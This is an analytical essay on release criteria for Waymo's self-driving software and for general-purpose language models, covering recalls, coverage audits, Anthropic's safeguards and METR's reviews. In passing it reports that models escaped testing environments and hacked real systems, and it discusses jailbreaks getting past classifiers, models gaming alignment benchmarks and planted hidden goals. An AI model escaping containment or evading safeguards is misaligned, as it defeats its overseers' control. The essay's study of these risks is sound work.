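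The first known case was on 22 September, about a week after Waymo had deployed the release broadly. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions between 25 September and 14 November. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the fleet was driving about two million miles a week that autumn, so there was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Not every violation leads to a citation, but at that rate a company would need about 3.5 million miles of test driving for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which supports the case for simulation.

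Waymo validated a correction and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Austin Independent School District's letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo's assurance of 5 November. Some cars did not yet have the correction, so those five do not show that it failed. But violations continued after the installation was complete, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 by mid-January. That is five more in about eight weeks, including some holiday weeks, which is a lower rate than before but well above zero.

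In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update.

In one of the later incidents in Austin, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. This account comes from NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and the investigators have not determined the probable cause. A simulation in which the remote assistant always answers correctly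 could not have produced this failure, however accurately it reproduced the bus.

In the flood case, too, the car detected the danger. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, identified the water as possibly too deep to cross, and drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, Waymo narrowed the approved scope of its service, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads with a higher risk of flooding. Like dropping Vietnamese from the emergency-call software's purpose statement, this restriction works before anyone knows how to fix the fault, but it relies on forecasting where floods will occur.

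In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the events covered by the recall, that the software failed to recognise the construction zone or that it gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. Waymo updated the software in June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

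*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem came back, with eight closed-lane incidents involving Waymo cars between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Another car drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo attributed the closed-lane events to unusual circumstances, that nobody was hurt in them, and that the company was still working on a remedy.

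The second recall that month came after a collision. A car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Engineers could list both hand signals and blocked views as conditions without ever testing a view that becomes blocked halfway through a signal.

### What the recall reports leave open

Waymo's engineers knew about school buses, floods and roadworks. The software had a ready-made question about school buses in January, and it recognised the water in April. In the terms of ISO 21448, these were known conditions in which the engineers had not discovered the hazardous behaviour. A critic could argue that "roadworks" is far too broad a description, and that nobody had imagined seven cars driving between cones to avoid another hazard. Whether a scenario counts as known depends on how finely engineers describe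 it, so both views may be right.

The reports on the school-bus, flood and construction recalls do not state whether Waymo had simulated these conditions beforehand. For the school-bus recall, there are at least three possible explanations for why the software was released with the fault. Waymo may never have simulated a long wait beside a school bus. It may have simulated one, but with a bus that behaved too predictably to trigger the fault. Or the fault may have appeared in simulation and reviewers may have judged it too rare or too mild to stop the release. More scenarios would help in the first case, a better simulator in the second and a stricter release criterion in the third.

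*Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which NHTSA sent to Waymo a week before the school-bus recall, required the company to describe all its tests and simulations of this behaviour, including the measures, criteria and findings. NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate from the 12 citations.

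It is also difficult to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers without knowing how often each met a stopped school bus, which counts of violations do not show. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo said in December 2025 that its November update had made the cars better than people at stopping for school buses, and it refused to suspend service near schools. Human drivers often pass buses illegally, and cameras on Austin's 519 buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year.

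### Four ways to fill the gaps

Building new scenarios from every recorded failure is the easiest reply to the critics, but those scenarios stay close to the original failures. After May 2026, Waymo had 13 real examples of cars entering freeway construction zones, and its engineers could vary the cones, speeds and light in each. Such scenarios may still reveal nothing about a closure with a different layout. The 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November suggest that neither the examples nor the variations covered enough, but they don't prove it, because the fleet had grown and the failure rate per freeway mile may have fallen.

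Learned world models, which are neural networks that generate a scene and update it as the car moves, may go further. Waymo (2026) announced one in February, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, most of them unrelated to Waymo's cars. Waymo trained it further to produce matching camera images and lidar, the laser measurements its cars use to judge distance. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and other traffic, or set the weather with a written description. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

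A generative model addresses one limit of replayed driving logs by filling in views that no camera recorded. Without those views, older methods of reconstructing a recorded street produce broken images when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. The model can also produce events that Waymo's fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

One of Waymo's demonstrations shows a simulated suburban cul-de-sac under water, with furniture floating in it. About ten weeks later, a Waymo car drove into a real flood. Waymo could therefore generate a flooded street before the failure, but that doesn't show it had tested its driving software on one, let alone on a flooded 40 mph road, where the recalled fault occurred. Testers still have to choose which floods to simulate. The announcement also contains demonstrations but no measurements of how closely the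 generated sensor data match real data from floods. Water is a demanding test of that match because a simulated surface can look convincing on camera and still return the wrong laser signal.

Targeted data collection avoids that problem because the data are real. In early December 2025 the Austin school district lent Waymo seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. Waymo said the session covered various light patterns and conditions, and that its performance had improved materially since the software update, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

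The four-hour parking-lot session was a small effort that may have helped, though it did not end the violations. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to catch the car, and the lack of citations doesn't show whether the new data, the new software or better answers from remote assistants made the difference.

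A coverage audit compares the tests with the conditions of use, most simply by counting combinations of conditions. The emergency-call engineers listed 54 combinations of language, accent, noise and distress. If their tests include 45 of them, they have covered 83% of the list, but the other nine could account for one call in 200 or one call in five. The city therefore has to weight each combination by how often it occurs, which it can learn by sorting the calls from a week of shadow running.

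The same week of calls gives an estimate of what is still missing. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. If a random sample contains n cases, and f₁ kinds of case appear in it exactly once, then

the share of future cases of a kind not yet seen ≈ f₁ / n.

Suppose the audit uses a longer list of attributes, the city sorts 7,000 calls, and 70 combinations appear exactly once. About 1% of future calls, or ten a day, will belong to combinations missing from the sample. If only seven combinations had appeared once, the estimate would be one call a day. The city can repeat the calculation each month to see whether the number is falling.

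This method is one of the few ways to estimate how much is unknown, but it has two limits. It requires a random sample of real use, so a company cannot apply it to scenarios that its engineers chose or generated. It also counts only the kinds that the sorting distinguishes. If nobody records whether a caller is Azorean or Brazilian, the two groups count as one kind and the audit will show no gap. Human listeners could reduce this problem by noting anything odd about a call as well as ticking boxes.

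### An experiment that would settle it

Supporters and critics could test their claims on failures that have already happened. For each failure, an independent team would receive the simulator and the data exactly as they were before the release. The team would write scenarios, run the software and list the faults it found. A second team would spend the same budget on supervised driving in ordinary traffic. Five Waymo recalls since December 2025 would be a small first sample, and other companies' recalls could enlarge it. The teams should be made up of people who don't regularly read the industry press, or who at least don't know which faults the company later reported, because anyone who had heard about the school bus failures would be likely to write scenarios about them.

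World models need a separate test. Engineers would remove every recording of one condition, such as flooded roads, from the data used to adapt the model. They would then have the model generate floods and compare the car's behaviour in them with its behaviour in the real recordings they had set aside. This would show whether general videos can replace a company's own data, which is the claim that matters for a fleet entering a new city. It would not show how the model handles conditions absent from all its training data, because Genie 3's original training videos probably contain floods.

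Regulators could collect much of the evidence without an experiment by adding three questions to the recall form: whether the company had listed the condition, whether it had simulated it, and whether the fault had appeared. If most companies had not listed the condition, critics would be right that engineers cannot foresee enough, and money would be better spent on sampling real use. If most had simulated the condition and seen no fault, the problem would be the simulators. If the fault had appeared and the company had released the software anyway, neither more data nor a better simulator would have prevented the recall.

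## Can a general-purpose model be tested against a purpose?

A regulator can ask a carmaker whether its engineers listed school buses among the conditions they tested. The developer of a large language model has no such list, because people use the same model to draft wedding speeches, repair spreadsheets, interpret blood tests and write software, and nobody decides the full range in advance. The engineers of the emergency-call software could count 54 combinations because they could name all four attributes, which the developer of a general-purpose model can't do.

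The purpose also determines what counts as an error. Suppose a user asks a model to shorten a text about a medicine, and the model leaves out the maximum dose. That may be a good edit for a magazine column but is dangerous in a patient leaflet. In the notation of distribution shift, the developer does not know P(x), how often each request will occur, and often does not know P(y | x), the right answer to each request.

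Developers and regulators have tried to work around this in four ways. They test for hazards that matter whatever the purpose, treat what people did with earlier models as the purpose, state what the model is not for, or leave the testing to companies that build products on the model.

### Hazards that matter whatever the purpose

Helping a stranger make a nerve agent would be a failure under any purpose statement, so developers can test for it without having one. The largest AI companies have based release conditions on this reasoning. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards before release. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic's (2026) post on the policy's third version.

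OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (revised April 2025) sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. At "Critical", the company also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) defines "critical capability levels", and the company runs tests designed to give warning before a model reaches one. If a model reaches a level that concerns misuse, the company writes a safety case, which a governance body must judge adequate before general release.

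### One threshold from definition to safeguard

Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons has the longest public record. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model had enough biological knowledge to help someone create dangerous weapons. These safeguards were aimed at attackers with fairly modest resources and expertise. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release if the model was far enough below the threshold, or if it had crossed the threshold but the stricter safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment had confirmed that no further safeguards were needed.

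By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests does not show that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, because that also takes laboratory skill. Anthropic therefore supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company calls this uncertainty about the risk a "zone of ambiguity".

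In May 2025, Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards as a precaution, before it had a clear answer. The main safeguards are classifiers, separate models that scan users' prompts and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Plans that Anthropic (2026) first published in 2024 also include access controls, slower and more thorough checks after the model answers, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards.

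With the safeguards in place, the release decision depends less on whether the model is dangerous and more on whether the classifiers work. That is easier to measure, but a block rate on a fixed set of prompts can mislead, because attackers try again. If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. In practice attempts are not independent, and the developer may close the account after the first few, but the 99% block rate is still weak evidence that the classifier would stop a determined attacker.

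Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks and has built an automated system to do the same. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company wanted the system to find at least as much as everyone in its bounty programme combined. It compared the two on its biological-weapons classifiers, using bounties that ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October. This shows that the system is good at finding jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that the classifiers can withstand them.

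A classifier can also fail because it isn't running on some of the traffic. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap it had not noticed earlier. If that happened here, no test of the classifiers' accuracy would have revealed the gap.

Anthropic has since changed both the threshold and the promise. It revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and the current version of the policy, 3.4, has been in force since July (Anthropic, 2026). The February rewrite separated what the company would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the rewrite abandoned Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's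 chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

### Anthropic's release hold

In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, and pushed back some launches. Its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause lasts until the classifiers improve. It is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training the next model (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

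The hold is good evidence that a hazard criterion can stop a launch that would earn money. It also shows that how well a classifier must perform depends on the model behind it. A classifier that was good enough for last year's model may not be good enough for a stronger one, even if it blocks the same share of attempts. Amodei gives no figure in that passage, so outsiders can't tell how far the classifiers fell short or what result would end the pause.

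Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Such limits matter because a general-purpose model is in use before its release. Johnson reports that over the summer, models from several companies escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. A criterion that applies only to public release comes too late to prevent such incidents.

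None of this shows whether a model does its work well. A model could pass every test for biological weapons and still mishear half the addresses in emergency calls. Anthropic's stated reason for the hold was unrelated to how well the models served ordinary customers, and a model that served them badly could have met the same standard.

Hazard tests also depend on purpose. A question about how a virus spreads may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack, and the right answer depends on which. Under its 2024 plans, Anthropic could adjust the safeguards for partners after checking how trustworthy they are and how beneficial their use is. Someone would have to write down what the model is for, at least for those partners.

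### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Unlike misuse, misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, does not require a person who wants to do harm. A classifier that looks for forbidden topics is little help against it, because the harmful act might be an ordinary-looking change to a computer program. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) therefore argues from several claims, much like a safety case. These include the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent some kinds of catastrophe. The company rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

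In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

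That last doubt is the most damaging. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a method always reports "low risk" when the risk is low, but also does so nine times in ten when it is high. A release criterion based on this method would pass nearly every model, and someone who began with a 20% suspicion of high risk should still have an 18% suspicion after reading a "low risk" report.

Arguing that a model is too limited to cause a catastrophe suits a general-purpose model, because the argument holds whatever the model is used for. But it stops working as models improve, and testers are already struggling to establish the limits of what models can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's capabilities. In February, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its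 threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR also concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. In its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

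Some of the best evidence about a model comes from public use, after the decision to release it has been made. In its review of Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) noted that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. This is an argument for releasing models in stages.

### Treating observed use as the purpose

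Hazard tests leave out nearly everything people do with a model, but a sample of past conversations would include it. For a product that already has millions of users, the sample is a kind of purpose statement, because it shows what people use the model for, how often, and how they phrase their requests, including requests no engineer would have thought of.

A sample of real conversations can correct a test writer's guesses about what people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for, which is about one in 50 of the election conversations. Someone writing political tests from imagination would probably start with that question. People more often asked for things like where a candidate stood on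 an issue, so the accuracy of those answers matters more to most users than whether the model declines to endorse anyone.

Anthropic did this analysis to understand how people use AI models, not to decide whether to release one. OpenAI goes further by replaying a sample of past conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

Rare uses remain hard to measure. Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations. If that is a share of the whole sample, it amounts to about five conversations, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0006% to 0.005%. A developer could not tell from so few conversations whether such requests had doubled since the previous month.

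The larger problem is that a better model changes what people do with it. Suppose a new model fails on 1% of short tasks and 20% of tasks that would take a person a whole day. In the old traffic, only 1% of tasks were that long, so the forecast failure rate is

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.2%.

After the release, people notice that the model can sometimes finish a day's work, and long tasks grow to 10% of the total. The failure rate is then

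0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 20% = 2.9%.

The model did exactly as well on each kind of task as the tests predicted, but its release changed which tasks people gave it. Something similar has been happening with Claude, which has taken on longer, more independent work in the past year, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). A sample of old conversations will be most out of date for the tasks the new model does best.

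Developers often lack data on business use too, because some companies have their AI provider keep none of their data, an arrangement known as zero data retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a replacement that stores the data in cloud systems the customer controls. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers in fields including finance, healthcare and law. Errors in these fields have serious consequences, and a developer may know least about how people in them use its model. Customers could help by running the developer's tests on their own stored conversations and returning only the scores.

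People also sometimes use a model for things outside its purpose. If developers defined the purpose as all past traffic, it would include fraud. They have to remove such uses first, which requires a rule about what the model is not for.

### Stating what the model is not for

A usage policy is more practical to test than a full purpose statement, because a list of forbidden uses can be short, while no one can list every permitted use of a language model. For each forbidden use, testers can write requests that the model should refuse and similar but innocent requests that it should answer. Like the decision to exclude Vietnamese from the emergency-call software, the policy narrows the claim to what the developer is prepared to support.

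Anthropic's new policy took effect on 12 November 2026. It clarifies the requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance, and adds controls for cases where Claude takes physical actions on its own. It also gathers the rules on deceptive campaigns into one section. The existing rules already prohibited these campaigns, but they didn't stop state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms from using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Putting the rules in one place mainly helps people who already intend to follow them.

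The list of forbidden uses also grows with the model's abilities. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extends the policy to new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography. There was little reason to forbid this while models couldn't do it. A negative purpose statement, like a sample of past use, is therefore least complete for new abilities.

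A policy limits how a model is used only when something enforces it, and its release criterion then needs both the share of forbidden conversations blocked and the share of permitted ones blocked by mistake. A developer that reports only the first can reach 100% by refusing everything. Suppose 200 of ten million conversations (0.002%) break the rules. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would stop 190 forbidden conversations and about 10,000 permitted ones.

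### Leaving validation to product builders

Suppose the supplier of the emergency-call software had built it on a general-purpose model that accepts speech. The software would still have a particular purpose, even though the model does not, so the supplier could write a purpose statement, work out the hazards and test on the city's calls, just as if it had trained the model itself. On this view, asking whether a language model is ready for release is like asking whether a steel beam is safe before anyone has designed the bridge. The beam's maker publishes its properties, and the bridge's engineer checks that the beam is strong enough for the bridge.

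When DoorDash changed the language model behind its food-ordering assistant, the company's own 50 test scenarios exposed faults in how the new model worked with DoorDash's software. No general benchmark could have found these faults, because they arose from the combination of the model and the software.

The EU's AI Act divides the duties along similar lines. Since August 2025, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the market has had to document it. If the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, the company must also evaluate it for broad hazards, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. The provider of the finished system, here the emergency-call supplier, must meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including the test thresholds and data requirements of Articles 9 and 10, and so must test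 the system for its purpose.

To test the model against a purpose, the supplier needs information that only the developer has. Article 53 requires the developer to give product builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and an annex lists the minimum information the developer must provide.

| What the supplier needs to know | Why it matters for emergency calls | In the Act's minimum list? |
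|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The developer may forbid emergency use | Yes |
| Maximum length of input | A long call may exceed it | Yes |
| Origin and selection of training data | Some accents may be scarce | Yes, but the level of detail is open |
| Whether the supplier's test recordings were in the training data | The test would overstate accuracy | Not specifically |
| What the safety filters block | A caller may describe an overdose or a bomb | Not specifically |
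| Results of the developer's own tests | They show where the model is weak | No |

The row on filters usually gets too little attention. A filter that stops a chatbot from discussing overdoses may be sensible for teenagers at home, but it could be fatal in a dispatch centre, where "he's swallowed the whole bottle" may be the most important sentence in a call. The supplier should test overdose calls as a separate slice of the test set.

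A supplier can measure a model's accuracy without the developer's help by testing it on new calls recorded after training has finished, since those can't have been in the training data. Critics object that product builders can't see that data, but this is a smaller obstacle to measurement than it first appears. It does make weak spots harder to find, because without a description of the accents in the training data, the supplier can't go straight to the scarce ones and has to rely on sampling. The supplier also needs to know when the developer changes the model, because a test on 400 calls per slice doesn't show how accurate a later version will be.

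Some hazards are beyond what any product builder can test for. The maker of a recipe app will not test whether the underlying model can help with a pathogen, and couldn't judge the answers if it did. Many people also use a model directly through a general chat service, with no product builder between them and the developer. If they ask it to interpret a blood test, they may be using it for a task that nobody has validated it for.

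Article 25 of the Act covers one version of this problem. Anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Once those duties apply, in December 2027, a city that used an ordinary chatbot to decide which emergency calls to answer first would become the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without realising it. The original provider would normally have to cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A line in a usage policy can therefore leave the city with less of the information it needs to meet its duties.

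### Evidence that would decide between the approaches

The four approaches make different predictions, so people could test them against each other. The disagreement over product builders is about whether general results predict how particular products will perform. The next time a developer replaces a widely used model, 50 companies that build on it could record their own test scores and failure rates in use, before and after the change. If the companies could tell from the developer's published results which products got worse, product builders could safely test less. If they could tell only from their own tests, developers should stop presenting general scores as evidence of readiness. The DoorDash case suggests the second outcome, but it is only one case.

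It is not yet known how much of a new model's observed use consists of new kinds of task. Developers could measure this by sorting conversations from the first three months after a release by whether the earlier sample contained that kind of task. They could then score their forecasts separately for the two groups. Past traffic would be a reasonable substitute for a purpose statement if new kinds of task made up 1% of use, but not if they made up 20%.

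Hazard tests are the hardest to settle, because the event that would prove them wrong is a catastrophe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that others could verify or falsify, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. One way to make such claims testable is for an independent group to train some models to hide a harmful goal, leave others unchanged, and give both to the assessors without saying which are which.

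If the assessors found the goal in all 20 altered models and raised no alarm about 20 ordinary ones, the lower 95% confidence limit on their detection rate would be 86%. METR's doubt about whether such methods would notice a higher risk would then be much weaker. If they found the goal in only ten of the altered models, a rating of "low" would mean little. The result would apply only to goals that people know how to plant, and a goal that arose by accident during training might be harder to find.

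## How strict should the criteria be, and who decides?

Even assessors who found every hidden goal could not say how much risk is acceptable. Similarly, tests of the emergency-call software measure how often it gets an address wrong, but the city simply chose its limit of at most 0.7% of calls. To justify that limit, the city would have to start from the harm that wrong addresses cause.

### From tolerable harm to a pass mark

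Suppose the city council decides that the software may cause at most one death or serious injury per million calls. Most wrong addresses do no lasting harm, because callers ring back and ambulance crews ask for directions. If one in 50 does, then

tolerable error rate = tolerable harm rate / share of errors that cause harm = (1/1,000,000) / (1/50) = 1/20,000.

It takes about 60,000 error-free test calls to show with 95% confidence that the model gets the address wrong in no more than one call in 20,000, by the 3/p rule for runs without a failure. A city with 1,000 calls a day would need two months of shadow running, with someone checking every address. If call takers reliably corrected nine out of ten wrong addresses, the model could err once in 2,000 calls and still meet that limit, so 6,000 error-free calls would be enough.

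The figure of one in 50 is the weak point. To show that no more than one wrong address in 50 causes harm, the city would have to follow up about 150 wrong addresses and find that none caused harm. Software that errs once in 20,000 calls would take about eight years to make that many errors. The city would have to study its call takers' past mistakes instead and assume that the software's mistakes are no more dangerous.

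The same calculation can also show how much harm a given error limit allows. If wrong addresses reach the dispatcher in 0.7% of calls and one in 50 causes harm, the city is accepting 140 harmful errors per million calls, or about 51 a year. A council that saw this figure would probably tighten the limit, unless it learned that its call takers already do worse.

Aircraft engineers can start from regulatory guidance that already links the severity of a failure to its permitted probability. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a pass mark for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a restricted area. A missing warning counts as a minor failure because the pilot should see the "No Entry" sign anyway. Minor failures may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours, and the sign detector's share of that allowance is two failures in 10,000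 taxi operations.

The detector examines 12 images and reports a sign if it finds one in at least six of them, so it fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, then

probability of failure = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. The result is two in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1 to leave a margin, so the model has to find the sign in 90% of images. A 99.98% requirement for the component therefore becomes a 90% pass mark for the model inside it.

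But successive images are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. Glare that hides a sign in one image will usually hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the detector misses a sign in either all 12 images or none, so a 10% miss rate means it fails at one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai considers the independence assumption acceptable for setting the requirement, as long as engineers verify the finished component on realistic sequences. Showing the required failure rate directly would take about 15,000 approaches to a sign without a failure, and a model could score well above 90% on single images without coming close to that rate.

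### Four standards for the same software

Absolute limits like these are one of four common standards. The others require a new version to be no worse than the previous one, no worse than a competent human, or good enough for the group it serves worst. The four standards can lead to different decisions about the same software. The invented figures below show how many wrong addresses reach the dispatcher per 1,000 calls in a city where 40% of calls are in Spanish and bilingual specialists currently answer them.

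| | English calls | Spanish calls | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call takers without software | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| Current version | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| New version | 2 | 9.5 | 5 |

The new version meets the absolute limit of seven, beats the current version and has half the call takers' error rate. It fails only if the city applies the limit of seven to each language. Spanish speakers would be right to object to its release, because they were better off with no software.

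Each standard has a weakness. An absolute limit can block software that makes fewer mistakes than the people it would help. If the council insisted on one error in 20,000 calls, the city would keep its call takers' rate of one in 100 until someone met the limit. A comparison with the previous version, such as a non-inferiority test, is easy to run but can't be used for a first release, and it lets later versions keep the first one's faults. The human standard depends on which people the testers choose. A floor for the worst-served group can block a release that would improve the service for other people.

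That last drawback is often avoidable. If the city uses the new version for English calls and leaves Spanish calls to the specialists, the overall rate is four per 1,000, lower than any in the table.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The largest public test of the human standard is Waymo's comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers. It covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table gives crashes per million miles.

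| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, notes that the September update was the first to express the results as crashes avoided. Waymo counts 841 fewer crashes with injuries.

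Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the road safety regulator, regardless of fault. The human figures come from police records in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

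Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar conclusion by another method in *Rise of the machines*, an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and kept the 22% that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, although that figure is based on two crashes.

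The choice of benchmark can change the estimated human crash rate about fivefold. For San Francisco, Waymo's comparison uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and makes no allowance for unreported crashes. Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on either measure, 90% fewer by its own and 76% fewer by the IIHS's, so the result is fairly robust to the choice of benchmark.

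Some of the reduction in injuries may come from empty cars. In almost half the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis, nobody was in the Waymo car. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how many injuries the empty seats prevented.

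The comparison has gaps that matter more for release decisions. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into construction zones. It doesn't treat deaths separately because, Waymo says, the cars have driven too few miles to detect a difference. It also pools all of Waymo's software versions. If a faulty release doubled the injury rate for four weeks while the fleet was driving two million miles a week, it would cause five or six extra crashes, but the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles.

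People also disagree about which human drivers self-driving cars should be compared with. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo defends the average as the right benchmark for measuring its cars' effect on the road, and says there are no public data for comparing them with taxi drivers across a wide range of crash outcomes. One group nevertheless claims that Waymo's cars have a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's existing for-hire fleet, but Miller (2026) rejects this. The UN's June 2026 rules use a competent driver as the standard, which is stricter than the average.

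### Can a good average excuse one failure?

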